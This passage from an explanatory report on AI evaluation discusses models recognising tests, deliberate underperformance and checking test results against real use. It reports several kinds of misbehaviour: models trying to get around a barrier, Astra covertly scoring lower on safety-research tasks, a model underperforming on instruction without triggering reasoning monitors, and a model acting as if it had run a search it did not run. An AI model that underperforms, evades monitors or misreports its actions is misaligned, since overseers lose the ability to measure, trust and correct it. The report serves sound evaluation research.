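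The models' reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test attempts and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. Their beliefs about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their environment. A model with that second belief might mistake a genuine warning for a trick and ignore it.

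These percentages alone could reflect differences between scenarios, since a clearer warning might make the right objective easier both to guess and to follow. So Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but naming the right objective substantially raised success and naming the wrong one substantially lowered it. This is good evidence that models' beliefs about the objective affect their behaviour. However, naming the objective also hints at the desired action, so an objective that a model infers for itself may have a smaller effect.

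A test that overstates how often models misbehave can still show which of two models is more careful. Infobae reports that OpenAI uses fixed sets of tasks to compare models and detect regressions. In the Astra system card, Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of attempts and Astra in 19%. If the gaps between test and real-use rates for these two models fall within the range found for the six models, both percentages are higher than the rates in real use, but Astra is still more careful. Even with the largest gap for Sol and the smallest for Astra, the rates would be about 27% and 9%. However, the range comes from only six models, and the test situations only roughly matched real ones.

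### Deliberate underperformance

A system may score low on a capability test because it can't do the task or because it holds back. *Propensities Please* (2026) notes that holding back is hard to detect because it has to be measured against a capability that may itself be unknown.

Neuropsychologists can sometimes detect when a patient is exaggerating a disability. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that someone who truly can't answer two-choice questions will get about half of them right. A patient who gets only 35 of 100 right almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. This check would miss the small language models in the study because they did not avoid right answers when told to underperform.

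Comparing the same system under two conditions is more informative than testing it under one. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI gave Astra matched programming tasks, described either as safety research or as work on capabilities. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria under the first description and 16% under the second. A tester who saw only the first figure would have underestimated Astra's ability by more than a third. OpenAI's Marcus Williams said there was no evidence of a strategy behind this, and suggested that the model finds such tasks dubious but does not want to refuse openly. The comparison establishes the shortfall whatever its cause, but it would not reveal a system that held back under both descriptions.

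Monitoring a model's reasoning does not reliably detect deliberate underperformance. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model could do so without alerting monitors designed to detect it. This doesn't show that Astra is inclined to underperform without instruction, but it means that a lack of alerts is weak evidence that a low score reflects a model's actual ability.

### Checking tests against ordinary use

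The most direct way to check whether test results transfer is to compare them with the model's behavior after release. Williams and colleagues forecast that behavior by cutting off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and having a new model write the next reply. Since the prompts come from real users, they contain few signs of a test. On all three measures of recognition, the rates in these simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

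The researchers then compared their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release. Where a rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. For the kinds that a conventional set of difficult prompts also covered, the simulations were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would match the previous model's.

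The worst forecast was of how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation's software and the real product's. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. A change in the surrounding software can keep test results from transferring even when the model does not recognise the test.

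Agents are harder to simulate because the simulation must also supply their tools' responses. In the Astra study, another model simulated many of these responses. A judge model shown a real and a simulated attempt side by side picked the simulated one as real 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Yet Astra showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6% of the simulated attempts, compared with 0.76% in the original work. That work came from several models, so the difference is not due to the simulation alone.

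Data from real use also have gaps. Williams and colleagues could use only conversations from people who had given permission, and they left out business customers and conversations with attached files. A language model labelled the misbehaviour both before and after release, so anything it consistently overlooked would be missing from both the forecast and the data used to check it. Outside researchers usually have no access to such data. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of older conversations instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

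Rare failures are the hardest to forecast. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Testers can look for such failures by constructing extreme situations, but those are the situations a model is most likely to recognise as tests.
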